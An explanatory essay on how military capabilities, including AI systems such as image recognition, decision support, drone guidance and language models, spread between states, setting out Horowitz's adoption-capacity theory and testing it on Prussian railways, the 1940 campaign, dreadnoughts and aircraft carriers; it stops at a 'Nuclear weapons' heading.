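# How military AI spreads between states, and why some armed forces adopt new technology faster than others

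## What it means for a military capability to spread

Military diffusion is the spread of a weapon, a technique or a way of fighting from the armed force that first uses it to other forces. Historians have traced it through gunpowder artillery, railways, battleships and nuclear weapons. Political scientists study it because its pace affects how long the leading military power stays ahead. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the newest case. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, writes that AI-enabled command systems and cheap, semi-autonomous drones are already reshaping the battlefields of Ukraine and the Middle East. But a force can have access to a technology for years before it can fight with it. Steckler identifies eight bottlenecks to the rapid AI transformation that the Pentagon wants, even though American companies build many of the strongest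 AI models.

### Owning a technology and fighting with it

Invention is making something new. Possession means only that a force has the technology, perhaps unused in a depot. Adoption is taking a capability into regular use, with the training, organisation and methods it needs. A military innovation is a major change in how a force organises and fights that raises its fighting power. A new device alone is not an innovation, and some innovations need no new device. The political scientist Michael Horowitz gives the example of French mass conscription in the Napoleonic period (Horowitz 2018, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*). Diffusion is the spread of technologies or innovations, between states or within one force. Emulation is a narrower term for deliberately copying another state's weapons, organisation or methods.

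Scholars disagree about whether some changes are innovations or adaptations of old tactics. Early in the war in Ukraine, The World's *Unmaking modern strategy* (2022) raised the question of whether the drones used in the first weeks were an innovation or whether drone scouts simply produced good combat footage.

Mid-nineteenth-century Europe shows why the distinctions matter. Horowitz writes that every country there gained access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time, but that the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to project power rapidly. Railways carried troops to the frontier, the telegraph let a headquarters direct columns that were far apart, and the rifle gave the infantry more range and accuracy. The army did not have to invent any of these technologies. Commerce had paid for much of their development, and merchants' demand for fast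 shipping sped up the building of dense rail networks.

Helmuth von Moltke, the Prussian chief of staff, wrote *Memorandum on a Possible War between Prussia and Austria* on 2 April 1866, a few months before the war. He estimated that Prussia could assemble its army on the Saxon-Bohemian border in 25 days because it had five railway lines. Austria had one line into Bohemia and would need 45 days to assemble 200,000 men. If Bavaria let Austria use its line through Regensburg and Pilsen, Austria would save about 15 days, cutting Prussia's lead from 20 days to 5. Moltke's figures for the thirty-first day add up to more than 250,000 Prussians against some 174,000 Austrians and Saxons without the Bavarian line, but the opposing army could reach 240,000 with it. He concluded that the outcome depended on how quickly each side could bring its troops to bear as well as on their number.

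These estimates come from a man pressing for early mobilisation, and they don't show how the trains actually ran. Part of the Prussian advantage was better and more plentiful equipment. Austria had railways, but only one line where it needed several, and its infantry carried muzzle-loading rifles against Prussian breech-loaders. Prussia also had an organisational advantage, because Moltke made the railway timetable the basis of the war plan and counted each corps by the day on which it could fight. Prussia was first only within Europe, since both sides in the American Civil War had already used railways and the telegraph on a large scale.

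The campaign of 1940 shows the difference between equipment and organisation more clearly. *Cavalry to Computer* (1994), by the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich in The National Interest, points out that British and French armoured forces roughly equalled the German ones in size and quality, and that both sides had modern aircraft and radios. But the Germans had spent the interwar years developing an operational concept that combined tanks, aircraft and radios, and an organisation to carry it out. Krepinevich finds the same pattern in as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century. The major armed forces acquired the new technology fairly quickly, and those that fell behind usually did so because they failed to build new concepts and organisations around it. Nuclear weapons are on his list but fit this pattern badly, because most states never obtained them.

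### The expectation that states copy what works

If organisation can be worth so much, rivals have good reason to copy it. The best-known version of this argument is in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), by the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz. Waltz argued that no authority stands above states to protect them, so each must look after its own security, and a state that ignores a rival's successful methods risks defeat. His theory implies that competing states will watch one another, quickly copy what works and come to resemble each other.

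The aftermath of Prussia's victories gives Waltz some support. According to *The Prusso-German RMA, 1840–1871* (RMA means "revolution in military affairs"), every other European great power except Britain had adopted the main technological and organisational features of the Prussian system within twenty-five years. Germany thereby lost its first-mover advantage, because the benefit of adopting a capability first lasts only until rivals adopt it too.

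Twenty-five years is a long time to be behind, though. Prussia overturned the European order in only five, from 1866 to 1871. By Krepinevich's account, Napoleon's opponents took at least a decade to become able to compete with his army, even though they had a very strong motive to hurry. Britain, also a great power, did not copy the Prussian army. A defender of Waltz could reasonably reply that an island with a dominant navy had less need of one, but then the argument depends heavily on what counts as need. Competition gives states a motive to copy, but that motive alone is not enough to predict which of them will manage it, or when.

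Horowitz writes that research since Waltz has shown emulation to be "far more complicated" than Waltz suggested. Horowitz's own explanation is based on financial intensity, meaning what an innovation costs to adopt, and organisational capital, meaning a force's capacity to change how it recruits, trains, promotes and fights.

### What a state can do about a rival's innovation

Copying a military innovation is only one way a state can respond to it. Horowitz's doctoral dissertation, *The diffusion of military power*, lists four options: adopting the innovation, countering it, forming an alliance or shifting towards neutrality.

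A state counters an innovation by looking for a way to defeat it without matching it. Horowitz's later book, *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), gives the example of aircraft carriers, which most countries have preferred to threaten with submarines and anti-ship missiles rather than operate themselves. A state can also rely on an ally for protection. Many states that could have built nuclear weapons sided with the United States instead, accepting alliance obligations but avoiding the cost of a weapons programme.

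Neutrality, in which a state withdraws from the contest so that a rival's new strength threatens it less, is harder to illustrate. Horowitz writes of states that dropped out of naval competition once carriers had made it too demanding, but a government can give up a naval race without becoming neutral in anything else. In his memorandum, Moltke expected Bavaria, a smaller power, to keep its army back until one side was winning and then join the victor. His guess concerned one war rather than a response to railways, and Bavaria in fact fought on Austria's side.

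A state that does not copy a capability may still have responded to competition by countering it or finding an ally, so a world with few carrier fleets does not by itself refute Waltz. Similarly, an army that buys radio jammers instead of AI-guided drones may be countering the drones rather than lagging. The strongest evidence against the simple expectation comes from states that tried to adopt a capability and could not. The Soviet Union had the money and naval experts who had studied Germany's experience, as Horowitz recounts, but it never built a carrier comparable to the American ones.

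### What counts as military AI

AI is harder to recognise than a railway or an aircraft carrier because the label covers many kinds of software that are built into other things. Horowitz likens it to electricity or the internal combustion engine for that reason. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers and officials drop the word as far as possible and name the system they mean, because an objection to one kind of system often does not hold for another. Four kinds matter most in comparing armed forces.

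Image-recognition software learns from large sets of example pictures to pick out objects, such as tanks or aircraft, in new ones. Project Maven, an American military programme, set out to do this with drone video. The underlying task is the same as tagging holiday photographs, so civilian progress carries over readily. Some products are very narrow, such as the face-recognition system that Clearview AI, an American company, has offered to Ukraine. The company says it built the system from 10 billion images, 2 billion of them from Russian social media. Wood and colleagues consider the system's reliability unclear.

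Decision-support systems sort data and suggest options, such as targets, to human staff. They date from the 1970s, when programmers wrote the rules by hand as branching decision trees; newer ones learn patterns from data. MetaConstellation, from the American software company Palantir, draws on satellites, radar, acoustic sensors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Palantir says the system alerts staff when conditions they have set are met and answers questions in plain English. Wood and colleagues caution that journalists often seem to repeat the company's marketing without examining it. They also raise the concern that, with any decision-support system, a bad recommendation may get through a human check because people tend to defer to a machine's suggestion.

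Drone guidance is software that steers an aircraft or munition for some or all of its flight. An FPV (first-person view) drone is a small, cheap aircraft flown by a pilot who sees through its camera. Jamming can cut the radio link between pilot and drone. In last-mile targeting, onboard software completes the final approach after the link is lost. More advanced systems operate without a pilot throughout an engagement, or coordinate many drones as a swarm.

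Language models, the technology behind chatbots, generate and summarise text. Vendors offer them to armed forces for writing briefings, drafting reports and querying databases in ordinary language. These kinds of AI overlap. For example, one decision-support system may use image recognition to find a vehicle and a language model to describe it to an officer.

Saying that a country "has military AI" therefore reveals very little, because the country might subscribe to a face-recognition service or fly autonomous swarms. Aggregate figures have the same problem. A December 2025 report from the Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, defines AI as digital or physical systems that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, with varying degrees of autonomy. It cites an estimate that world military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion between 2022 and 2023. A total based on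 such a broad definition gives some indication of enthusiasm for AI but almost none of what any army can do. The anonymously compiled *Global Military AI Tracker*, which leaves out the United States and China, counts "defense-relevant drone/autonomy activity" as domestic military AI. It flags cases based on drones alone, but a country with a modest drone programme can still appear in the same column as one that trains its own models.

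*The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration* (Warner and Romansky, 2026) calls missing definitions and unreliable data a bigger obstacle to governing military AI than advanced weapons are. Secrecy makes the problem worse, since governments often publish least about the systems that matter most.

### Four steps from announcement to changed force

A more useful question is how far a particular force has taken a particular system. Four steps cover most of the distance.

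| Step | What the force has done | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Announced | Declared a plan, a budget or a contract | Speeches, strategies, contract notices |
| 2. Tested | Tried the system in trials or exercises | Trial results, exercise reports |
| 3. Fielded | Put the system to use in units, on regular duty or in combat | Accounts of operations, deliveries to units |
| 4. Fielded with changed organisation and doctrine | Also altered its units, its training and its doctrine, the official account of how it intends to fight | New units and posts, revised courses and manuals |

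Troops can use a system at the third step without the training and organisation it needs, so full adoption comes only at the fourth. Even then, the change is a military innovation only if it is major and raises fighting power. The scale measures how deeply a force has absorbed a system. A high rating does not show that the system wins battles, since armies have written mistaken doctrine before. Each system is rated separately because the same army may have fielded image recognition but only announced a drone swarm.

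*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command, the American headquarters responsible for the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System while running Operation Epic Fury. Use by a working headquarters in a real campaign puts the system at the third step. Kane and Chaudhry go further and place AI "at the heart of American warfighting". The fourth step would require evidence that Central Command had reorganised its staff around the software, that officers now trained differently because of it, and that the new methods had entered doctrine. Even heavy use in one operation does not establish any of that.

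An organisational change may be only an announcement. Defense One (2026) reported in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* that in September 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was planning such a command. A planned command is still at the first step, whatever drones the troops already fly.

In 2018 Horowitz judged that no use of AI yet amounted to a military innovation, and that AI in war had not even reached the stage of the tank's first appearance in the First World War. The comparison with the tank is now out of date, because AI has since been used in combat in Ukraine and the Middle East. His judgement about innovation is harder to overturn, because the many reports of AI systems in action do not show whether the forces using them have changed how they fight.

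## Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz distinguishes the money needed to adopt a military innovation from the reorganisation it requires. An army may be able to pay for a new weapon but not to reorganise around it, or the other way round. He argues that these two requirements, and each state's ability to meet them, mostly explain which states adopt an innovation and how fast it spreads. He calls this adoption-capacity theory.

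### The steps of the argument

The theory covers only major military innovations. According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, Horowitz counts a change as major only if it matters to leading armed forces.

Horowitz starts from the premise that a state cannot copy an innovation before it has some idea of what the innovation can do. He therefore looks for a "demonstration point", the moment when a first mover's action makes the innovation's full potential reasonably clear to everyone else. For nuclear weapons, this was the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945. The demonstration point is harder to date for a technology that improved over decades, such as the aircraft carrier, and the choice of date affects which states appear slow to adopt it.

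States that know about an innovation then face two demands in adopting it: its financial intensity and the reorganisation it requires. Horowitz uses the term "organisational capital" both for what an innovation requires, which is the same for every force, and for what a force has, which varies.

A state can adopt an innovation successfully only if it has enough money and enough organisational capital. Even a large surplus of money does not quickly make up for a shortage of organisational capital. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, an article published the same year as the book, Horowitz writes that states often cannot convert one kind of military capacity into another in the short or medium term.

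Together, these individual results determine how fast an innovation spreads. The more money or organizational change it requires, the fewer states try to adopt it and the longer it takes to spread. Uptake often follows an S-shaped curve, in which a few risk-takers adopt first, then most of the others, and finally the stragglers. The requirements can also fall over time. Horowitz argues that nuclear weapons became cheaper to acquire as information about them spread and more scientists gained experience with them.

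Besides money and organisation, a state's response to an innovation depends on its goals, its geography, the threats it faces, its domestic politics and what it knows about the innovation. Horowitz treats these other factors as background conditions, which his theory does not explain.

Horowitz's theory treats adoption as a yes-or-no outcome for each state and doesn't account for quantity. The reviewer in the Yale Review of International Studies points out that the Swiss Guard and the Chinese army both have rifles, which is of little help in comparing their power.

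### Measuring the financial cost

Horowitz judges financial intensity partly by unit cost, meaning the price of one ship, one aircraft or, for AI, the computing power and hardware behind a system. He also asks whether the technology has civilian uses. When it does, commercial customers pay for much of its development and companies have a reason to sell it widely, as happened with the railways that Prussia used. His contrasting example is stealth technology, which few states can imitate because it is expensive, complex and wanted only by armed forces.

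Unit cost can be a misleading measure when a force needs very large numbers of something cheap. If a small drone costs $500, it ranks near the bottom of any scale of unit cost, but an army that uses up a million of them a year must spend $500 million every year. Horowitz means financial intensity to cover all the resources a state has to mobilise, so unit cost is only a proxy for it. The proxy works well for battleships, which navies buy a few at a time, but less well for ammunition and anything else a force uses up in large numbers.

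### Measuring the capacity to change

Organisational capital is harder to observe. Horowitz borrowed the idea from research on companies, where analysts estimate it by subtracting the value of a firm's physical assets from its stock market value. They attribute the remainder to intangibles, such as how well the firm works. Armed forces have no share price, and such a remainder could reflect almost anything, so Horowitz uses three more specific measures.

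The first measure is the breadth of the force's critical task, meaning what it believes its main job to be. Horowitz draws on the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who studied government bureaucracies. An organisation that confuses its goal with its usual method finds it hard to change the method. Horowitz gives the example of the US Army in Vietnam, where its focus on overwhelming firepower led to search-and-destroy missions and to counting enemy bodies as a sign of progress. This focus also made counterinsurgency methods harder to adopt. Horowitz considers the US Marines' definition of their objectives broader than the Army's. He codes this measure from each force's internal documents.

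The next measure is spending on experiments, which can be found in budgets. A force that regularly pays people to try disruptive ideas has staff who know how to test one and some practice in acting on the results. In *Special Abu Muqawama Q&A* (2010), an interview published by the Washington think tank CNAS, Horowitz recommended that the United States fund basic research and encourage experimentation to keep its organisational capital high.

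The last measure is age, which Horowitz counts from the last time the state changed its regime or lost a major war, so an army with centuries-old regiments can still be young. By this rule, the German army was 7 years old in 1940, counting from Hitler's takeover in 1933, and the French army was 69, counting from the end of the Franco-Prussian War in 1871. The difference fits the result of the campaign in France. But age alone can't explain how well armies fought, because Italy's army was only 18, counting from the start of the Fascist regime in 1922, and it fought badly in Greece and North Africa.

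### Why age might bring rigidity

The reasoning about age comes from the American economist Mancur Olson, whose *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) tried to explain why some economies grow faster than others. His explanation centred on "distributional coalitions", groups that press for the special interests of their members. According to *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, he held that such groups accumulate as long as a society stays stable. They decide more slowly than the people or firms in them because many parties must bargain over a crowded agenda, so a society full of them is slow to adopt new technology.

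A national catastrophe can break up the coalitions. According to Wink's reading notes on the book, Olson attributed the rapid growth of West Germany and Japan after 1945 to the wartime destruction of their old order. This is why Horowitz counts a military's age from its most recent lost war or change of regime.

In an armed force, the equivalent of a coalition is a group whose careers depend on a particular way of fighting, such as fighter pilots in an air force. Horowitz argues that the longer an organisation operates, the more levels of command it adds and the more points there are at which somebody can block a decision. Its members gain standing from particular skills, and they resist anything that makes those skills less relevant. Defeat may discredit the leaders and leave their successors with less to protect.

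Olson's argument does not apply perfectly to armies, because his coalitions are independent groups that must bargain with one another, whereas a general can give orders. Horowitz concedes in a footnote that strong leadership from the top might overcome the problem. The reviewer in the Yale Review of International Studies suggests that old organisations may have survived because they adapted well. Horowitz's measure of age strengthens this objection, because a state that has not lost a major war for a century may owe that record to an army that kept up with change.

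Experience is a handicap only for some kinds of innovation. Horowitz relies on business research, including Clayton Christensen's work on makers of disk drives, which found that large firms do well when an innovation improves on what they already do, but badly when it requires new tasks and very different routines. An old and experienced navy should therefore be quick to adopt a better gun for its battleships, but slow to adopt something that makes battleships less important. Political scientists have since disputed whether age is the right measure, or whether size would be better.

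### Four combinations of demands

Each cost can be high or low, which gives four combinations.

| What the innovation demands | Speed of spread | Established powers | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much money, much reorganisation | Slowest; the first mover's lead lasts longest | Gain if they can also reorganise | Mostly shut out |
| Much money, little reorganisation | Slow, limited by wealth | Keep or widen their lead | Shut out until they can pay |
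| Little money, much reorganisation | Uneven | At risk from their own habits | Gain if they are flexible |
| Little money, little reorganisation | Fast; the first mover's lead is short | Lose part of their advantage as others catch up | Catch up, but gain no lasting lead |

In the CNAS interview Horowitz says that expensive innovations "help the rich get richer". If adoption means buying a costly new platform, the richest states do best. Innovations that require reorganisation can have the opposite effect, because the routines that made a force excel at the previous way of fighting hold it back.

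A leading power is most at risk when an innovation is cheap but requires major reorganisation. It can easily afford the equipment, and may well own it, without making the changes needed to benefit from it. Horowitz puts the German combination of tanks, aircraft and radios in this class. He expects such innovations to "spread haltingly", in a passage that the business writer JJ Sutherland quotes. He also thinks new powers that master the changes can overtake bigger but less nimble opponents.

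When an innovation is both expensive and disruptive, wealth helps an established power adopt it, but habit gets in the way. The prediction therefore depends on whether any wealthy state is also flexible. If one is, it can expect a long lead.

How quickly an innovation spreads should also affect the length and intensity of wars. If it spreads slowly, one side may have it while the other does not, and the war may be short. If it spreads quickly, both sides can use it against each other, and the fighting is likely to be more intense.

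The Yale Review of International Studies lists carriers as high in both financial and organisational demands, nuclear weapons as high in financial demands and low in organisational ones, suicide bombing as the reverse, and battleships as medium in both. None of the book's cases is low in both, so Horowitz's prediction that cheap and easy innovations spread fast and give only a brief lead rests more on the theory's logic than on a historical test.

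### An illustration with two invented militaries

In a hypothetical example with made-up numbers, a rich country called Arden can spend 100 units of money on a new capability, while another country, Belmark, can spend only 20.

In this example, each military gets a score from 0 to 10 on each of the three measures of organisational capital, and its overall score is the average. Arden sees its job as winning tank battles, so it scores 2 for breadth of critical task. It spends well on experiments and scores 6. It has not lost a war or changed its regime for 120 years, so it scores 1 for age. Its average is 3. Belmark sees its job as defending the country by whatever means work, so it scores 9 for breadth. It has little money for experiments and scores 4. It lost a war 15 years ago, so it scores 8 for age. Its average is 7.

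Suppose four innovations appear, one for each combination of cost and organisational demand. Each costs either 80 (expensive) or 10 (cheap) and requires an organisational score of either 6 (disruptive) or 2 (easy).

| Innovation | Arden (money 100, organisation 3) | Belmark (money 20, organisation 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive and disruptive (80, 6) | Can pay but not reorganise | Can reorganise but not pay |
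| Expensive and easy (80, 2) | Adopts | Cannot pay |
| Cheap and disruptive (10, 6) | Can pay but not reorganise | Adopts |
| Cheap and easy (10, 2) | Adopts | Adopts |

Only Arden adopts the expensive, easy innovation, because Belmark can't afford it. Arden could buy the cheap, disruptive one many times over, but only Belmark can use it. Neither country adopts the expensive, disruptive innovation, and each may instead look for an ally or a way to counter that innovation.

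These results depend heavily on how the three measures are weighted. If only experimentation counted, Arden would score 6 and Belmark 4, so Arden would adopt all four innovations and Belmark only the cheap, easy one. The measures can conflict for real forces too, since a rich, old military may also have the largest research budget, as the United States does. A prediction about such a force is only as reliable as the reasons for trusting one measure over another.

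### Is the account circular?

A reviewer in the Yale Review of International Studies thinks Horowitz's theory risks being circular, because he never defines organisational capital precisely and it is difficult to measure. An analyst might infer that an army had high organisational capital because it adopted an innovation successfully, then cite that capital as the cause of the success.

Horowitz anticipated the problem and proposed measuring capacity "ex ante", using evidence from the period just before the innovation appears. To test the theory on the campaign of 1940, for example, a researcher would study the years before the war, reading French, British and German documents to see how each army described its job, comparing what the armies spent on experiments, and counting the years since each state's last defeat or change of regime. None of this evidence depends on who won, so the theory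 could be proved wrong if a force scored high and failed, or scored low and succeeded.

That answers the charge in principle, but in practice the researcher knows how the campaign ended and may read a French manual as narrower than it would have seemed in 1935. Age leaves the least room for hindsight because years are easy to count, but its link to flexibility is also the most doubtful. Budgets are also objective if records survive and people agree on what counts as an experiment. Horowitz calls the versions of these measures that he applies to terrorist groups "far from perfect" and a first step.

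Horowitz estimates how much organisational capital an innovation requires by looking at the force that adopted it first, but one case cannot show which of that force's characteristics the innovation required. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, began its suicide bombing campaign in 1982, very early in its existence, and he infers that the tactic suits young organisations. But Hezbollah also had Iranian support and was operating amid a civil war.

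This method also limits what the theory can forecast. There is no benchmark until someone has adopted the innovation, so the theory is better at predicting later adopters than the first one. Anyone applying it to an innovation that has not yet appeared must guess its organisational requirements.

### Wanting an innovation and being able to adopt it

The theory explains whether a state can adopt an innovation far better than whether it wants to. The reviewer puts a submarine at about $100 million with a crew of 25, and a fighter jet at $85 million with some 20 people to fly and maintain it. The demands look similar, but far more states operate fighters, surely in part because landlocked countries don't need submarines. Neither machine is a major military innovation in itself, so the example does not refute Horowitz, but it shows how much his two requirements for adoption can leave unexplained.

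Horowitz raises three objections to the view that threats and rivalry drive adoption. He says that this view leaves out financial and organisational capacity, and that it may predict which states try to adopt an innovation but not which succeed. He also says that threats are hard to observe directly, so scholars tend to infer a threat from the fact that a state armed itself, which makes the explanation circular.

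The reply about success and failure is the strongest, because a theory based only on motives cannot easily explain why the Soviet Union failed with aircraft carriers after decades of trying. The complaint that rival theories omit capacity is weaker because, as the reviewer notes, it comes close to criticizing them for differing from Horowitz's theory.

A government that wants an innovation badly enough can also increase its capacity to adopt it. The reviewer observes that states typically spend between 1 and 10 per cent of their national income on their armed forces, so a sufficiently frightened government could multiply its military budget several times. North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite having one of the world's poorest economies. In the invented example, Belmark could afford the expensive, easy innovation if fear led it to raise its spending from 20 units to 80. But a government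 can't lower the age of its army by decree, or quickly change what its officers believe their job is. The theory is therefore more convincing about organisational constraints than about financial ones.

Horowitz assumed that all terrorist groups have an interest in new tactics such as suicide bombing, because they face a constant threat of extinction. In *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli object that this assumption leads him to treat every group that did not adopt suicide bombing as unable to adopt it, which gives his theory artificial support. The assumption would be even harder to defend for states, and Horowitz himself writes that national armed forces vary substantially in how much interest they take in a given innovation.

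Horowitz says in the book that a state's ability to absorb an innovation's demands helps to explain its choices as well as its success, so a government that expects to fail can decide not to try. The reviewer, who also complains that the theory gives states no foresight, reads Horowitz too narrowly. The reviewer argues that if only the innovation's demands determine who tries, and a state's own means matter only afterwards, then every state should make the same attempt and many should fail.

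But the theory is harder to test when states anticipate failure. A state that did not try to adopt an innovation because it expected to fail looks the same from the outside as one that was never interested. Researchers can sometimes distinguish the two using cabinet papers and staff studies. Failed attempts are better evidence because they leave little doubt that the state wanted the innovation.

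Correctly predicting that a force has the capacity to adopt does not explain how it carries out the change. In *Innovating in War*, a later doctoral dissertation, Lopez finds that scholars have explained the decision to adopt much better than its implementation. He focuses on cases in which a special-purpose organisation within the larger force, which he calls a lead agent, takes charge of implementation.

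## Four historical tests: battleships, carriers, nuclear weapons and suicide bombing

Horowitz tests adoption-capacity theory on four innovations: the battlefleets that followed HMS Dreadnought in 1906, carrier warfare, nuclear weapons and suicide bombing. He rates how much money and reorganisation each one required. Those ratings imply how far and how fast each innovation should have spread, which can be checked against the record of who adopted it.

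### Battleships after HMS Dreadnought

Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought in December 1906. It carried ten 12-inch guns, while most battleships of the time carried four heavy guns and many lighter ones. Its steam turbines made it faster than any other battleship. According to *Dreadnought* (2007), an article in *War in History*, Britain had previously reacted to other navies' innovations. Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, now accepted the technical risks of both the new armament and the new engines.

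Horowitz rates both demands as medium. Herwig (2015) records in *The battlefleet revolution, 1885–1914* that HMS Warrior, the height of naval design in the early 1860s, cost £265,000. Dreadnought cost about £1.8 million, nearly seven times as much. Crews had to learn to aim all the heavy guns together at long range, using electrical instruments that linked the observers to the turrets. But a dreadnought was still a battleship, so officers who had made their careers in battleships had little to lose from it. The theory therefore predicts that states with large naval budgets would adopt it fairly quickly.

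Eleven states had a dreadnought in service by the end of 1914.

| Year | States commissioning their first dreadnought |
|---|---|
| 1906 | Britain |
| 1909 | Germany |
| 1910 | United States, Brazil |
| 1912 | Japan, Austria-Hungary |
| 1913 | Italy, Spain, France |
| 1914 | Argentina, Russia |

1914-1918-online's *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy* lists seven leading European powers of the period, six of which are in the table. The seventh, the Ottoman Empire, had ordered two dreadnoughts from British yards, but Britain seized both in August 1914. Austria-Hungary was one of the weaker powers on the list. Carpenter, in the International Journal of Naval History, describes the admirals behind its building programme as aggressive and politically astute. Horowitz gives little emphasis to this kind of domestic influence.

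Money affected how many ships each state could build. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 20 dreadnought battleships and Germany had 13, not counting battlecruisers, which were faster but had thinner armour. Horowitz argues that the dreadnought's improvement over earlier battleships helped newcomers such as Germany gain on Britain, because they had no large, outdated fleet to rebuild or abandon. Germany did gain but never caught up. The British government raised taxes in 1909, partly to pay for more dreadnoughts, and from 1912 Germany gave priority to its army.

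Brazil shows that a navy can buy new warships without changing how it recruits and treats the sailors who work them. It bought two dreadnoughts, among the most powerful warships in the world, from British yards and had both by October 1910. In November their crews mutinied against flogging and threatened to shell Rio de Janeiro, then the capital. Brazil nevertheless ranks among the first four adopters by ships in service, ahead of Japan and France.

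*Power and Arms* (Larsen, 2018) recounts that between 1850 and 1880 the French navy was the first to deploy a steam-powered warship, an ironclad and a steel-hulled warship, among other firsts. It gained no lasting advantage because internal disputes kept it from building a strategy around them. From the 1870s, French theorists argued that torpedo boats and submarines would displace the battleship. Horowitz treats these small craft as a separate "flotilla" innovation. France invested heavily in them and didn't commission a dreadnought until 1913. It also relied on Britain, which guarded the Channel and the North Sea under arrangements made in 1912 while France concentrated its battleships in the Mediterranean. Smaller naval states such as Sweden and the Netherlands kept to coastal-defence ships and torpedo craft.

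The prediction fits reasonably well, but it was easy to satisfy, because Horowitz's theory allows anything between rapid and slow diffusion for an innovation that is medium in both respects. Spain, Brazil and Argentina were not leading powers, and their purchases owed at least as much to local rivalry and prestige as to unusual capacity.

### Aircraft carriers

Horowitz rates carrier warfare as highly demanding in both money and organizational change, so he expects few adopters and a long lead for the first to master it. Atlantic Council's *A thought experiment in bureaucratic rivalries, foregone technologies, and alternative histories* puts the cost of the American carrier Gerald R. Ford at about $12 billion and notes that France took twelve years to build the Charles de Gaulle.

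The organisational demands are harder to see from outside. A carrier crew must launch, recover, refuel and rearm aircraft on a crowded, moving deck. *Aircraft Carrier Flight Operations at Sea*, a study of American crews, found that they depend on many formal and informal rules that experienced people take for granted and seldom put into words. A navy does not acquire these rules just by buying a carrier.

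Britain's HMS Argus, the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, entered service in 1918. In February 1922, when the Washington naval treaty limited the major fleets, neither the American nor the Japanese navy had operational experience with carriers. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Midway Sheer Luck or Better Doctrine* says that both had to rely mostly on what they could learn from the British.

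The American and Japanese navies learned from the Royal Navy and then overtook it. Horowitz writes that the Royal Navy, the best in the world at using battleships, at first wanted carriers to supply aircraft that would spot for the battleships' guns. The Americans and Japanese turned the carrier into a mobile airfield that could strike on its own.

The contrast is a matter of degree. In November 1940, 21 aircraft from the British carrier Illustrious attacked the Italian fleet at Taranto and put three battleships out of action, so Britain had learned to use carriers for more than spotting. Thirteen months later, Japan sent about 350 aircraft from six carriers against Pearl Harbor. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* describes American carrier aviation as fragile and uncertain in doctrine at first, until combat experience during the war made it the centrepiece of American sea power.

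Even Japan's striking force was very new. An article quoted in Farley's *Moving Targets and Intelligence Failure* (2011) says that by December 1941 the force had 50 per cent more flight decks than when it began exercising together that summer, and had learned to launch and coordinate very large groups of aircraft. An assessment of Japanese naval aviation made in June would have been badly wrong by December.

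This comparison is some of the best evidence for the organisational half of the theory. All three navies could afford carriers, and Japan's, which had the smallest economy behind it, went furthest with them before the war. Horowitz's specific measures explain the comparison less well. Japan's armed forces were 54 years old in 1922, counting from the change of regime in 1868, which fits the theory. But neither Britain nor the United States had lost a major war or changed its regime for more than a century, so age cannot explain why the American navy did better than the British one.

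Other differences between the navies also mattered. The Royal Air Force controlled Britain's naval aircraft for most of the interwar period, while the American navy kept control of its own. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 gave Japan a reason to favour carriers. The Association for Asian Studies' *Passing the Baton* says they pushed Japan towards air power by restricting its surface warships, and that Japanese naval pilots then improved their skills and tactics in the fighting in China.

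After 1945 the United States kept a long lead, as Horowitz predicts. Britain invented the angled flight deck and the steam catapult, which the Americans adopted, but it retired its last large carrier of that generation in the late 1970s to save money. The Soviet Union built two helicopter cruisers in the 1960s, followed by the Kiev class of carriers, according to CIMSEC, an American centre for maritime research. The four Kievs flew helicopters and short-range jump jets. The Soviet navy's first carrier for conventional jets, the Admiral Kuznetsov, entered service only as the Soviet Union was collapsing.

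Horowitz treats this record as a failure of capacity, but the Soviet navy may not have wanted an American-style fleet for most of that time. Huckabey (2018), in a study of American naval thought, describes one school of experts who believed the Soviet navy's main purpose was to defend its nuclear missile submarines in waters close to home. A rival school saw an offensive threat, and Huckabey concludes that both could claim to have been right. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Scratch One Flattop* (1986) describes American reformers who cited Soviet tactical doctrine as evidence that the large carrier would not be the capital ship of the future. If the defensive reading is even partly right, the Soviet case is weaker evidence that the navy was unable to adopt carriers than it first appears.

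China is a better test because it clearly wants carriers. E-International Relations' *Comparing Russian and Chinese Aircraft Carrier Ambitions* cites a 2010 report by China's State Oceanic Administration that called carriers necessary for competing with the United States. A Chinese company had bought an unfinished Soviet carrier from Ukraine in 1998, and the navy commissioned it as the Liaoning in 2012. The navy added the Chinese-built Shandong in 2019 and the Fujian in November 2025. The Fujian's electromagnetic catapults can launch heavier aircraft than the ramps on the first two ships.

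China has also begun to reorganise its navy around carriers. In 2023 the navy handed most of its land-based combat aircraft to the air force, leaving its aviators freer to concentrate on carriers. In June 2025 the Liaoning and the Shandong operated in the Pacific at the same time, which Japan's defence ministry had not seen before. China has not yet used its carriers in combat. It took 27 years to go from buying a hull to commissioning a carrier with catapults, even though its military budget was growing fast. That is about the pace one would expect from the theory for an innovation with high financial and organisational demands. China's experience also shows that a determined state can eventually meet those demands.

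The number of states that have adopted carrier warfare depends on how adoption is defined. A reviewer in the Yale Review of International Studies complains that Horowitz requires something close to an American carrier group, which excludes even France, with the Charles de Gaulle. Under a looser definition, Britain, France, India and China would all count today. The strict definition partly explains the very slow spread that seems to confirm Horowitz's theory.

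### Nuclear weapons

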